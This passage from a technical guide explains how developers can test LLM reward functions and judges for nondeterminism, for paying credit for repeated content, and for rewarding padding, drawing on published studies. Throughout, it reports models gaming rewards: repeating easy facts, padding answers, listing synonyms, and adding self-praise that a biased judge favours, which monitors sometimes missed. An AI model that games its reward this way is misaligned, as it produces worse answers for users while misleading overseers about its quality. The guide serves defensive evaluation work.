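Suppose one response in ten is noisy, with a minority share of 5%, and the developer can make 600 calls. Scoring ten responses 60 times each has about a 63% chance of revealing any disagreement, mainly because there may be no noisy response among the ten. Scoring 300 responses twice each has about a 94% chance. Two calls give different scores for a noisy response only 9.5% of the time, but the sample contains about 30 noisy responses. After finding one, the developer can score it many more times to estimate how noisy it is.

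These calculations assume that the responses are independent and that each could have revealed the fault. Ding and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested whether switching off the network would change the verdicts on code that the SWE-bench Pro benchmark had accepted. All 281 solutions were still accepted. But switching off the network changed the configuration for only 59 of them, all written in Go, so the other 222 could not have revealed an effect. By the same arithmetic, zero failures in 59 cases is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 4.95%. Ruling out a rate above 3% would have taken 99 such cases. Even 59 may overstate the evidence, because the solutions came from only 25 tasks and so may not be independent.

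### What the repairs cost and what they leave

| Repair | Cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed seed or temperature 0 | Almost nothing | Effects of batch size and hardware; any error in the score that becomes fixed |
| Deterministic judge server | Slower judging, and usually a self-hosted judge | Changes after a hardware or software upgrade |
| Average of k scores | k times the judging cost | Noise, reduced by a factor of √k |
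| Majority vote of k verdicts | k times the judging cost | Cases where the judge is nearly undecided |
| Longer time limit | Machine time on slow or stuck programs | Responses close to the new limit |
| Frozen packages and recorded web replies | Set-up work | Correct responses that need something not in the recording |
| Removing flaky tasks | Lost training tasks | Failures too rare for the filter to catch |

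A fixed seed makes the random choices in sampling repeatable, but as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, it does not make the arithmetic repeatable. As with a cache, the judge's score for a given response no longer changes, but it is still one random draw, and a slightly different response can get a luckier one. Turning sampling off did not make the judges more accurate in Haldar and Hockenmaier's experiments. On the summary task, Qwen3-32B scored 79.4% on average in single sampled runs, 79.2% without sampling and 80.6% with a majority vote over three runs. The other two judges also scored highest with the vote and lowest without sampling.

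Thinking Machines Lab removed the effect of batch size by rewriting the GPU programs to add numbers in the same order for every batch. All 1,000 completions of the Feynman prompt then matched. In a separate speed test, the deterministic server took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the serving library SGLang adopted the method, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts SGLang's overhead at about 34%. The slowdown can be larger on a shared server. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed determinism forced the whole batch onto the slower programs, and throughput fell by 56%. Newer designs reduce the slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) achieves determinism by controlling the size of the batches, and its throughput is 15% to 324% higher than that of the rewritten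 programs.

Averaging repeated scores reduces the noise from any judge. The judge's noise gives the leaflet reward a standard deviation of 0.05. Averaging four scores lowers that to 0.025, and averaging 25 lowers it to 0.01. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), the judge Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 space mission plans five times each. The reliability of a single score, roughly the share of the variance that reflects real differences between the plans, was 0.75, and the reliability of the mean of five scores was 0.94.

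Whether a developer can afford to score each response many times depends on the judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) estimates that grading 1,000 tasks from HealthBench, a set of medical questions with rubrics, costs $0.08 with the small open-weight model GPT oss 20B and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6. Opus graded one criterion at a time, while GPT oss 20B graded up to three. At those prices, scoring each response 25 times would cost $2 with GPT oss 20B and $3,330 with Opus.

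A majority vote helps least when the judge's verdicts are most evenly split. If 5% of calls return the minority verdict, a majority vote of three calls returns it 0.7% of the time. If 40% do, a vote of three returns it 35% of the time and a vote of eleven 25% of the time. In Yagubyan's data, a vote of three matched the verdict of all 50 calls about 90% of the time, and reaching 95% took eleven calls. On the noisier half of the tasks, reaching even 90% took 15. In such cases the average of the verdicts is often a better reward, because a majority vote would round an average of 0.6 up to 1 and lose the information that the verdicts were split.

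For time limits, the approach that needs the least compute is to rerun only the programs that time out, on a machine with less load. Rerunning every failed test until it passes is riskier, because a wrong program that passes 5% of the time has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. This would turn many correct rejections into false positives.

### Deterministic and wrong

Gupta and Joshi distinguish random verifier errors from systematic ones, which depend on a property of the response such as its format. Scoring the same response repeatedly can reveal only random errors. For example, the verifier in Xin's audit that accepted 10,001 in place of 10,000 would make the same error on every call.

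Such faults can be common. For the experiments in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), the researchers built their own evaluator for SWE-bench coding tasks and ran the known correct solutions through it. On 23 of 50 tasks, the correct solution failed every time. The researchers traced the failures to five causes, three of which lay entirely in the evaluator. A repeat test would have passed all 23 tasks because their results never changed, but running one known correct solution per task was enough to expose the faults.

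A repair for nondeterminism can introduce a systematic error that testing with one correct solution misses. Ding and colleagues reconstructed a grading set-up that avoids network calls by storing in advance every software package that the reference solution needs. The reference solution passed on all 11 tasks they selected. But of 15 other solutions that the benchmark had accepted, six failed all three runs because they needed package versions that the store lacked. When the researchers added those packages, all six passed all three runs. The tasks were hand-picked, so the result can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, but it suggests testing each task with several accepted solutions that differ from the reference.

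Averaging has a similar limit with LLM judges. The essay judges in *LLM Judges as Raters* scored consistently, but on only one of four sets of essays did even the best judge come closer to the human scores than a second trained rater. If the leaflet judge overrates long answers by 0.2, the average of 25 scores for a long answer will still be about 0.2 too high.

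## How do you test whether a reward pays for repeated content?

To test whether a reward function rewards repeated content, the developer has to add a copy of some content to a response and see whether the reward rises, because scoring the unchanged response again won't reveal this.

The leaflet response that names two side effects in two sentences scores 0.5, of which 0.2 comes from the matching code. If the developer repeats both sentences, the code counts four matching sentences and the matching part rises to 0.4. The judge's score stays at 0.6, so the total rises to 0.7, although a patient would learn nothing new. If the code counted distinct facts instead, the matching part would stay at 0.2 and the total at 0.5.

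A real judge might give the repetitive version a lower score, but that score has only half weight, so it would have to drop from 0.6 to 0.2 to cancel the gain. A drop to 0.4 would still leave the total at 0.6. A strict judge can therefore hide the counting fault until someone replaces the judge, which is another reason to test the matching code with the judge's score fixed.

### Rewards that pay for copies

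The leaflet code checks whether each sentence in the response matches a fact. If it instead checked whether each of the five reference facts appeared in the response, no fact could earn credit twice.

Rewards for reasoning steps can have the same fault. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward for a single competition problem, counting the pairs of whole numbers from −100 to 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. An LLM judge checks for five milestones, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. Each milestone is a yes-or-no question, so a response can earn it only once. If the reward had added 0.05 every time the response set up the factorisation, repeating that opening step twelve times would have earned 0.6, as much as all five milestones together.

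Scores based on a proportion are also vulnerable. FActScore, a popular measure of factual accuracy, splits a text into short claims, checks each against a source such as Wikipedia and reports the share that the source supports. It judges each claim separately, without considering the paragraph as a whole. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that mixes up two men called Dick Hanley, one from American football and one a swimmer, and still scores 100%. For the same reason, a repeated claim counts again. If c of a text's n claims are true, adding k copies of a true claim changes the score from c/n to

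$$\frac{c + k}{n + k}$$

which is higher whenever the text contains a false claim. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times.

Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, Mistral-7B, to write biographies that repeat easy facts. Its FActScore was 78.0%, compared with 54.0% for the ordinary model. The repetitive biographies also listed alternatives where a fact was uncertain, so repetition may not account for the whole difference. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in a set of summaries, then appended repetitive sentences. With enough of these sentences, the falsified summaries scored higher than the originals. Neither experiment used reinforcement learning, so they show what the score rewards but not whether a model would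 learn to produce it in training.

Recall, the share of reference facts that a response contains, can also reward repetition. An exact second copy of a fact adds nothing, but restating the fact in other words gives the matching code another chance to recognise it. Suppose the code recognises any one wording of a side effect 80% of the time. A response that states all five side effects once scores 0.4 on average from the matching part. If it states each in two wordings, and the code's misses are independent, the chance of recognising each side effect rises to 96% and the average score rises to 0.48. A model could therefore learn to state each fact twice unless the reward discourages extra sentences.

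### From exact copies to paraphrases

Copying the whole response is the easiest edit to automate, and it exposes simple counting faults. It can't expose the fault in FActScore, because it doubles both the true and false claims and leaves their ratio unchanged. To expose that fault, the developer has to copy one sentence that already earns credit. Adding a reworded version of the sentence is harder to do reliably, but it shows whether a reward function that ignores exact copies still gives credit for paraphrases.

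The table applies these edits to a four-sentence response. Two of the sentences name side effects that are in the leaflet, and two name side effects that aren't. Every score except the share of true claims gives 0.1 per item, and the code is assumed to recognise every rewording.

| Edit | Matching sentences | Share of claims that are true | Matching sentences, ignoring exact copies | Reference facts found |
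|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Copy the whole response once | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Add three copies of one true sentence | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Add three rewordings of one true sentence | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Only the last column passes every test. The developer should start with sentences that already earn credit, because rewording a true sentence that the code missed may rightly raise the reward. In that case, the test has found a false negative in the matching code.

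Copying the final answer mainly tests answer checkers. Suppose a verifier takes the last number in a response as the answer, and a correct response ends "The answer is 12. I checked it in 3 ways." The verifier reads 3 and gives no reward. Copying the answer to the end raises the reward to 1, but the original response already deserved 1, so its reward of 0 is also a false negative. If repeating a wrong answer gets it accepted, the code that extracts the answer is faulty.

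Paraphrases need checking because rewording can add or lose information. "You may feel sick" restates "this medicine can cause nausea", but "you may feel sick for the first few days" adds a detail that might deserve credit. For the leaflet task, a developer could write three wordings of each of the five reference facts, check all fifteen by hand and reuse them in every test.

To find which copy earns the credit, the developer can score the response as it grows. Ding and Soricut (2017), in *Cold-Start Reinforcement Learning with Softmax Policy Gradient*, split the reward for a summary or an image caption into the amount that each word adds:

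$$\Delta r_t = R(y_{1:t}) - R(y_{1:t-1})$$

They used these increments in training, but the same calculation works as a test. If we calculate the increments per sentence instead of per word, the matching part of the leaflet reward adds 0.1 for each of the four sentences when both facts appear twice. The third and fourth increments should be zero. The method also works on unedited responses that happen to contain repeats, as long as the reward function can score an unfinished response.

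Some related edits belong in separate tests. Repeating an action in a many-turn environment requires a replay. Appending phrases that state no facts is a form of padding. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) does this with summaries.

### Why guessing needs its own test

A response can also gain reward by listing many different candidates. If a model ignores the leaflet and lists twenty common side effects, one per sentence, it may well include all five correct ones. The matching part gives the full 0.5 because it deducts nothing for the fifteen wrong sentences. Counting distinct facts doesn't prevent this, since the list contains no copies.

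A one-sided test would miss this too, because the leaflet reward stays the same when wrong side effects are added to a response, when it should fall. The check for guessing should therefore require the reward to fall when the developer adds candidates known to be wrong. For a question with one answer, the developer can put a wrong answer beside the right one and check that the pair doesn't get full marks.

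A common remedy is the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the listed items that are correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 can encourage a model to guess, even though it penalises wrong guesses. Suppose two items are correct and the response lists one of them. Precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. Adding a right guess would raise F1 to 1, and adding a wrong one would lower it to 0.5. Since the possible gain is twice the possible loss, a guess raises expected F1 if its chance of being right is above one in three.

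In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions of people in video clips. Their reward is an F1 score that removes duplicates, merges synonyms and groups related emotions before comparing the model's list with human labels. Adding "joyful" to a list that already contains "happy" doesn't change the score, so the reward should pass a duplication test. The trained model still produced long lists of emotion words. Lian and colleagues explain that adding synonyms doesn't lower the score, and each extra word is another chance to match a label.

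### What the repairs miss

The simplest fix that also catches paraphrases is to credit each fact in a reference list only once, because every wording of a point matches the same entry. Many tasks have no reference list, so their reward functions have to compare the response's claims with one another.

Jiang and colleagues do this with entailment, the relation in which one sentence follows from another. Their filter, CORE, selects a set of claims in which none follows from any other, favouring informative claims, and scores only that set. A language model trained on entailment compares the claims. With the filter, the FActScore of the repetitive biographies fell from 78.0% to 21.9%, while that of ordinary biographies fell only from 54.0% to 49.6%. On medical questions, however, where the underlying metric was SAFE, the score of ordinary answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. Without human judgements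 of the right scores, it is hard to know how much of that drop was correct.

Any comparison by meaning can miss real duplicates or flag false ones. If it fails to recognise a paraphrase, the copy still earns credit. If it treats "dizziness" and "drowsiness" as the same side effect, a complete answer to the leaflet task loses 0.1. Measures of general similarity are risky because they can match "may cause drowsiness" with "does not cause drowsiness", which share most of their words. An entailment check should separate those two, but its accuracy depends on the model that judges entailment.

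A cap has to suit the task. The leaflet reward's cap of five sentences fits a leaflet with five side effects. If the leaflet had eight, a response that correctly listed them all would get no credit for three, while a response that listed only two could still earn the maximum by repeating them.

Penalties for repeated phrases are cheap and need no reference answers. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, started with a reward of one point per 100 words and multiplied it by the share of trigrams (sequences of three words) that are unique:

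$$R = \frac{\text{words}}{100} \times \frac{\text{unique trigrams}}{\text{all trigrams}}$$

Since a text has almost as many trigrams as words, this amounts to about one point per 100 unique trigrams. A 100-word response with no repeated trigrams gets a reward of 1. Appending an exact copy doubles the length but adds at most two new trigrams, where the copies meet, so the reward rises only to about 1.01, compared with 2 without the penalty. If the copy is paraphrased, most of its trigrams are new, and the reward can still reach nearly 2. The penalty also lowers the reward when repetition is appropriate. If a 200-word song contains a 30-word chorus three times and has no other repetition, only about 72% of its trigrams are unique, so it loses 28% of its reward.

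Lian and colleagues penalised long lists instead. They tried three multipliers, which apply when the model lists more words (m) than there are correct labels (n):

$$P_1 = \frac{1}{m - n + 1}, \qquad P_2 = \frac{n}{m}, \qquad P_3 = \frac{\log n}{\log m}$$

With three correct labels and six words, the multipliers are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.61. All three penalties stopped the overlong lists and lowered performance only slightly, from 68.4 points without a penalty to between 67.6 and 68.1. Over three runs, the differences between the penalties were too small to rank them. However, the strictest, P₁, caused what the paper calls reward degradation. P₃ is meant to be the gentlest, but if there is only one correct label, log n is zero and any longer list gets zero reward.

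Clay and colleagues subtract 0.3 if the judge finds that a response goes round in circles and its final answer is wrong, but the total can't fall below zero. A response that reaches the first three milestones has earned 0.20, so the penalty leaves it with the same reward as a response that made no progress. The penalty isn't needed to prevent double credit, because each milestone already counts only once, and it could punish a response that restates an equation to check it.

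### When repetition deserves credit

Some tasks require repetition. A song may need a chorus after every verse, a form may need the patient's name on each page, and a company may require the same licence notice at the top of every code file. If a response leaves out the last chorus, pasting it in improves the song and should raise the reward. A duplication test would wrongly report that rise as a violation.

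The developer can record which kinds of repetition each task requires, as with the contracts in Xin's audit of verifiers, and leave those edits out of the test. The developer can also start from responses that already contain every required repeat. For example, adding another chorus to the end of a complete song should not raise the reward.

After fixing a reward that favors repeated content, the developer also needs to delete the repeats from a response that requires them and check that the reward doesn't rise. The trigram penalty alone fails this test, because deleting two of the song's three choruses raises the share of unique trigrams from 72% to 100%. Kim and Seo's reward multiplies the penalty by length and narrowly passes, since the shorter song has about as many unique trigrams as the original. The full reward for such a task would also need to check that the choruses are there.

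### Do models learn to repeat themselves?

Kim and Seo come closest to a controlled comparison. They trained models based on LLaMA-2-7B with and without the trigram penalty. In a preliminary study, rewarding length alone produced unwanted repetition, though they don't report how much. In the main experiment, they tracked quality with a separate, stronger reward model. Under the length reward, quality improved for the first 1,000 to 1,500 training steps, then declined while the length reward kept rising. With the trigram penalty, quality also declined eventually, but much less. The length reward and the trigram penalty together often encouraged irrelevant content, which the penalty cannot detect.

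Short training runs may miss such a decline. Earlier researchers reported good results from rewarding length alone, but Kim and Seo note that those runs lasted at most 400 steps.

In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured repetition directly while training mathematics models without checking their answers. Their reward gives one point for a valid expression in the answer box and up to one more for length, with the most given at half the maximum length. Appending an exact copy to a correctly formatted response at a quarter of the maximum would raise the total from 1.75 to 2, provided that the format stayed valid, but doing the same at half the maximum would lower it from 2 to 0. A duplication test that used only long responses would therefore miss that repetition can raise the reward.

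Xin and colleagues tracked the longest duplicated passage in each response, adjusted for the response's length. This measure was high at the start, dropped sharply after about 15 steps and then stayed stable. The same early repetition, mostly stacks of answer boxes, appeared in a model they rewarded for correct answers, so the length reward can't have been the only cause. A developer who finds repetitive responses should compare them with the untrained model's before attributing the repetition to the reward.

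A stable average can hide individual failures. In one response from the same work, a model solving a problem about dog walkers kept getting x = 0, which the question rules out. It wrote that it would solve the problem "step by step again" and kept repeating the same equations. Xin and colleagues suggest that models may exploit the length reward this way, but a model can also get stuck in a loop without a length reward.

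There is less evidence on step rewards. Clay and colleagues say that models often repeat early steps to collect partial credit, but they don't measure it. With their milestone reward, the success rate on the competition problem rose from 4% to 92%, compared with 10% when only the final answer counted. The reward combined the once-only milestones with the penalty for circular reasoning, so we can't tell from this result whether the penalty was needed.

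## How do you test whether a reward pays for padding?

Padding is added length that gives the user nothing. Testing for it takes more care than testing for duplication, because a new sentence might be useful to someone, whereas an exact copy adds no information.

### Choosing the padding

The table lists five kinds of padding for the leaflet task, starting with those that most certainly deserve no credit.

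| Padding | Example | Why it might deserve credit |
|---|---|---|
| Whitespace | Five blank lines at the end | Spacing can carry meaning in poems or Python code |
| Restated question | "You asked which side effects the leaflet names." | It can confirm how the model read an unclear request |
| Stock filler | "It is important to be well informed about any medicine." | A rubric may ask for general advice |
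| True but irrelevant fact | "Many medicines come as both tablets and liquids." | Relevance is a matter of judgement |
| Wordier paraphrase | "It is possible for this medicine to bring about a feeling of nausea." | Rewording can add a detail or make a point clearer |

If adding blank lines raises the reward, that is almost conclusive evidence that the reward function favors padding. When adding a paraphrase raises it, the developer still needs to check the paraphrase for new information, as in a duplication test. But few judges are likely to give a higher score for blank lines, so passing the whitespace test is only weak evidence of how the reward function treats filler. *CoLD* (2025), which removes length bias from models that score individual steps of mathematical reasoning, attributes that bias to redundant phrasing and wordy transitions as well as to the number of tokens. The developer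 therefore needs to test several kinds of padding, in several amounts. In many-turn environments, extra turns can be padding too, but they need a different test.

A language model can write the filler. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) prompts a model to add sentences that are on topic but redundant, without new information or a change of style. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked for a few "explanatory or transitional phrases". An explanatory phrase could help a reader, so they had people rate the rewritten answers and confirmed that the quality had not changed. They count a score change in either direction as bias, whereas only a rise matters in a padding test.

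### Why a correlation with length proves nothing

The editing is necessary because a correlation between length and reward in a set of scored responses doesn't show that padding raises the reward. Suppose the leaflet reward consisted only of the matching part, with one credit per side effect. Responses that name four side effects would be longer than those that name two, and would score 0.4 instead of 0.2. Length and reward would be strongly correlated, although padding would add nothing to the score.

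A reward function can also favor padding when length and reward are uncorrelated. Suppose a judge adds 0.1 to any long response, and the model tends to ramble when it has missed something. Short responses name four side effects and earn 0.4. Long ones name three and earn 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The correlation between length and reward is zero, but padding any short response would raise its reward to 0.5.

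Adding padding to the same response avoids both errors because the facts, the task and the style of the original text stay fixed. In statistical terms, the padding is a treatment, and the average change in reward is its treatment effect. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches using a sentiment classifier as a stand-in for a reward model, since length should hardly affect its output. They selected film reviews so that the positive ones were increasingly likely to be long. As this correlation grew, the effect of length estimated by simply comparing long and short reviews grew too, while their estimate of the treatment effect stayed near zero.

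### When a language model rewrites the response

Appending a fixed paragraph leaves the rest of the response unchanged. A wordier paraphrase isolates length less well, because a language model that rewrites a text usually changes more than its length. GPT-4o, which Reber and colleagues used, corrected spelling without being asked and sometimes answered a question it was supposed to rephrase.

Their remedy is to rewrite twice. For a short response y, the obvious estimate of the effect of length is

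$$R(\text{longer}(y)) - R(y)$$

and theirs is

$$R(\text{longer}(y)) - R(\text{shorter}(\text{longer}(y)))$$

GPT-4o has rewritten both texts in the second formula, so any tidying affects both and cancels out. One example tests whether beginning a film review with a vowel changes a reward model's score. A badly misspelt review that began "It wsa great" scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also fixed the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that the vowel lowered the score by two points, but comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that it had no effect.

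The same happens with length. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers with their scores from the reward model ArmoRM. With a single rewrite, the longer version scores higher all eight times, by 0.019 on average. With two rewrites, it scores higher five times, by 0.002 on average. Eight answers are too few to draw a conclusion from, but in the full experiments the plain comparison also gave much larger effects of length than the double rewrite. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of the plain comparison. Their results are a reason to distrust correlations, but they tested reward models from 2024 or earlier, so the findings may not apply to current models.

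The method assumes that the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and that they add to the reward independently of length. This is plausible for changes to spelling but doubtful for changes to information. When instructed to make an answer longer and "change *nothing* else", GPT-4o added an explanation to an item in a list of the advantages of solid-state drives. The method therefore measures how being longer affects the reward, and the longer response may deserve part of any increase. To isolate the effect of padding, a developer still has to read the rewrites. Cost is not much of an obstacle, since rewriting about 25,000 film reviews twice cost roughly $60.

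### How much judges favour longer answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on the scores of a reward model fitted to human preferences. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) concluded that this training relied to a surprising extent on making responses longer. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), the preferred responses in preference datasets tend to be longer, so a reward model can learn length as a substitute for quality. LLM judges also tended to favor longer responses. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a judge compares chatbots, to correct for length after the judge has given its verdicts. This helps rank chatbots, but a reward function has to give each response a sound score during training.

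More recent measurements differ on how much of the bias remains. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4's score is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, so it may be due to chance. The scores also contradict the paper's own list of claims, in which every judge prefers the shorter answer.

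*Reliability without Validity* (2026), by contrast, reports a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench. The paper warns against generalising from that result because it used only one rubric and one way of measuring length differences. Its scale is not comparable with Soumik's. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that take images as well as text were more vulnerable to wordy answers than to the order of the answers.

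All three had judges choose between two responses, while the leaflet judge scores one response at a time, so their figures may not apply to it. Checking the judge against a benchmark's reference scores isn't enough to show whether it rewards padding, because those scores can fail to penalize padding themselves. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a reference that gives 10 out of 10 both to a suitable title for an article and to a long, incoherent text with a title buried among poems and unrelated instructions.

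The padded version should keep the format of the original. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred answers with markdown formatting to plain prose with the same content, with bias scores from +0.40 to +0.76. The formatting score was larger in magnitude than the length score for every judge except Llama, for which it was nearly as large. If the padded version also gains headings or bullet points, the test can't separate the effect of length from the effect of formatting.

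A rubric can favour longer responses even if the judge does not. In one study cited by *Reward Bias Substitution*, criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the rubric weight. Among responses to the same prompt, longer ones met more of these criteria, but length was not correlated with meeting criteria that require something to be absent. This correlation does not show that padding raises the score, because the longer responses may have contained more of what the rubric required. Adding true but irrelevant facts to a response would show whether the judge also counts a criterion as met when the response only comes close to meeting it.

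### Filler that a judge likes for other reasons

A judge may favour certain filler whatever its length. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL to study what happens when a judge has a known bias. One judge scores the response against a rubric. A second looks for a particular feature, and the reward rises by 0.5 if it finds one:

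$$\text{reward} = \text{rubric score} + 0.5 \times (1 \text{ if the feature is present, otherwise } 0)$$

The features are particular words, blessings, praise of the response itself, and a fixed structure, but not length. Still, a closing sentence praising the model's own answer is padding, because it gives the user nothing. A padding test would catch the fault only if its list of filler included such sentences.

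Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO in eight settings, pairing each of the four features with an instruction-following dataset and with HealthBench. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of them. The table shows the training step at which the exploitation became clear. The odds ratio, taken from the first 60 steps, is the odds of finding the feature in a successful response divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses.

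| Task | Favoured feature | Odds ratio | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instruction following | Fixed structure | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |

On both tasks, the model learned a feature sooner if that feature already tended to appear in good answers. Six runs of one small model are weak evidence, though the pattern held when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus. The result suggests that stock phrases from the model's own high-scoring responses are a good source of padding for tests. If the better leaflet answers often end with "I hope this helps", that sentence belongs on the list.

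In the two remaining settings, blessings in instruction following and fixed structure on HealthBench, the model never exploited the bonus, perhaps because it rarely produced those features by chance. The reward function still rewarded them, so a training run without exploitation does not show that a reward function is sound. Exploitation can also go unnoticed when it does occur. Monitors that judged a few responses from each sampled step, without comparing early and late training, missed three of the six cases.

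The damage could be large. Before training, the model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training with the unbiased judge raised this to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

### A reward for three lines of reasoning

A reward function written in plain code can also reward padding. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026) used a language model to write 50 reward functions for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested each by training a small Llama model for 500 steps. The winning function counts lines of reasoning and gives 3.0 for three or more, 2.0 for two, 1.0 for one and −1.0 for none. It does not check the answer, but three fixed rewards in every run check the answer and the format.

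This reward function rewards padding by design. If a response's reasoning is the single line "48 ÷ 2 = 24, and 48 + 24 = 72", adding "Let me think about this" and "This is an interesting problem" on separate lines raises the reward by 2. The correctness reward is 3.0 for an exact answer and −1.5 for a wrong one, a difference of 4.5, so two lines of filler add almost half as much as getting the problem right. Copying the first line twice also adds 2, because the code doesn't remove duplicates, although Ahmadi and colleagues describe the function as counting distinct lines. Blank lines add nothing because the code skips them.

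The result of a padding test depends on the length of the test responses. Under this reward, a response with three lines gains nothing from a fourth. The trained model wrote about six lines on average, and only about a tenth of its responses had three or fewer, so a padding test on its responses would nearly always pass.

Ahmadi and colleagues checked for padding by auditing the trained model on 1,319 test problems. Correct responses averaged 6.47 lines of reasoning and incorrect ones 5.51. The share of lines containing arithmetic was also higher in correct responses, at 0.63 compared with 0.51. They argue that a model padding with empty lines would show no such difference. They conclude that the evidence does not support the simplest padding explanation, though subtler hacks remain possible.

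That conclusion is fair but narrow. Empty lines never earned the reward, so ruling them out is little evidence against lines of filler. The average of six lines doesn't help much either, because the reward stops rising at three. Padding would most likely appear in responses that would otherwise have had one or two lines, and the audit doesn't identify those. The comparison of correct with incorrect responses is also a correlation, and the two groups may come from different kinds of question.

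The most useful missing figure is the average number of lines written by a model trained with only the three fixed rewards. If that model also averaged six lines, the line reward probably had little effect on length. If it averaged two, someone would need to read the extra lines to check whether they are padding. Accuracy rose from 43.8% with the fixed rewards alone to 64.9% with the line reward added. Ahmadi and colleagues chose the winner on the same test problems, which inflates its score somewhat, but the gap is wide. Writing out more steps may have helped. A padding test can demonstrate the fault in the code in seconds, but it is still unknown whether the model exploited it here.

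### Three reasons why responses get longer

Developers often notice padding only because responses get longer during training. The reward, the training algorithm or the problems themselves can cause that growth.

GRPO's usual formula averages over the tokens of each response, so each token's push is divided by the response's length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token gets a push of −0.01 in a 100-token answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages each token of a long wrong answer less strongly, and wrong answers can get longer even if the reward function ignores length. For correct answers the effect reverses, because each token of a short answer is encouraged more strongly.

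Dr. GRPO, the variant that drops the division by the standard deviation, also drops this division by length. *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's first reasoning model, describes another fix, which is to add up the contributions of all tokens in the group and divide by the group's total length. Every token in the example then has the same weight, 1/1,100. The training system can also introduce a bias towards short responses, because they finish first. Magistral's designers required the lengths used in training to match the lengths the model produces.

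A padding test cannot detect either problem, since both leave the reward unchanged. To check whether the algorithm is responsible, the developer can train twice with the same reward and change only how the algorithm handles length. If the reward is causing the growth in length, that growth should shrink when the developer repairs the reward and leaves the algorithm alone.

The growth may also be legitimate, since harder problems need more reasoning. If so, limiting the model to shorter reasoning should lower its accuracy, whereas cutting padding should not.

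Reading the responses is a less reliable way to find the cause. In one CHERRL run, the second judge rewarded particular words related to "empower". Wang and colleagues gave several automated investigators the training logs without telling them the cause. One reported "length optimization" and another "empower-anchored length inflation". The responses probably did get longer, but a length penalty would not have removed the judge's preference for those words.

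### Testing length penalties in the opposite direction

A length penalty is the obvious fix, but it needs its own test. The developer deletes something the user needs from a response and checks that the reward doesn't rise.

In the leaflet task, a sentence that names a side effect adds 0.1 to the matching part. Suppose the sentence has eight words and the judge's score stays fixed. A penalty of 0.01 per word subtracts 0.08, so including the sentence still raises the reward by 0.02. A penalty of 0.02 per word subtracts 0.16, so deleting the sentence raises the reward by 0.06. In general, the penalty per word must be smaller than the value of a needed point divided by the number of words it takes to state. The test should therefore delete the points that take the most words to state.

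Soumik also ran the same test on the five judges, using 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a truncated version of the longer one. The judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would have scored 100%, so this test means little without the padding test.

*Magistral* keeps its penalty small and applies it only near the maximum length:

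$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le l_{\max} - l_{\text{cache}} \\ -0.1 \cdot \dfrac{|y| - l_{\max} + l_{\text{cache}}}{l_{\text{cache}}} & l_{\max} - l_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le l_{\max} \\ -0.1 & |y| > l_{\max} \end{cases}$$

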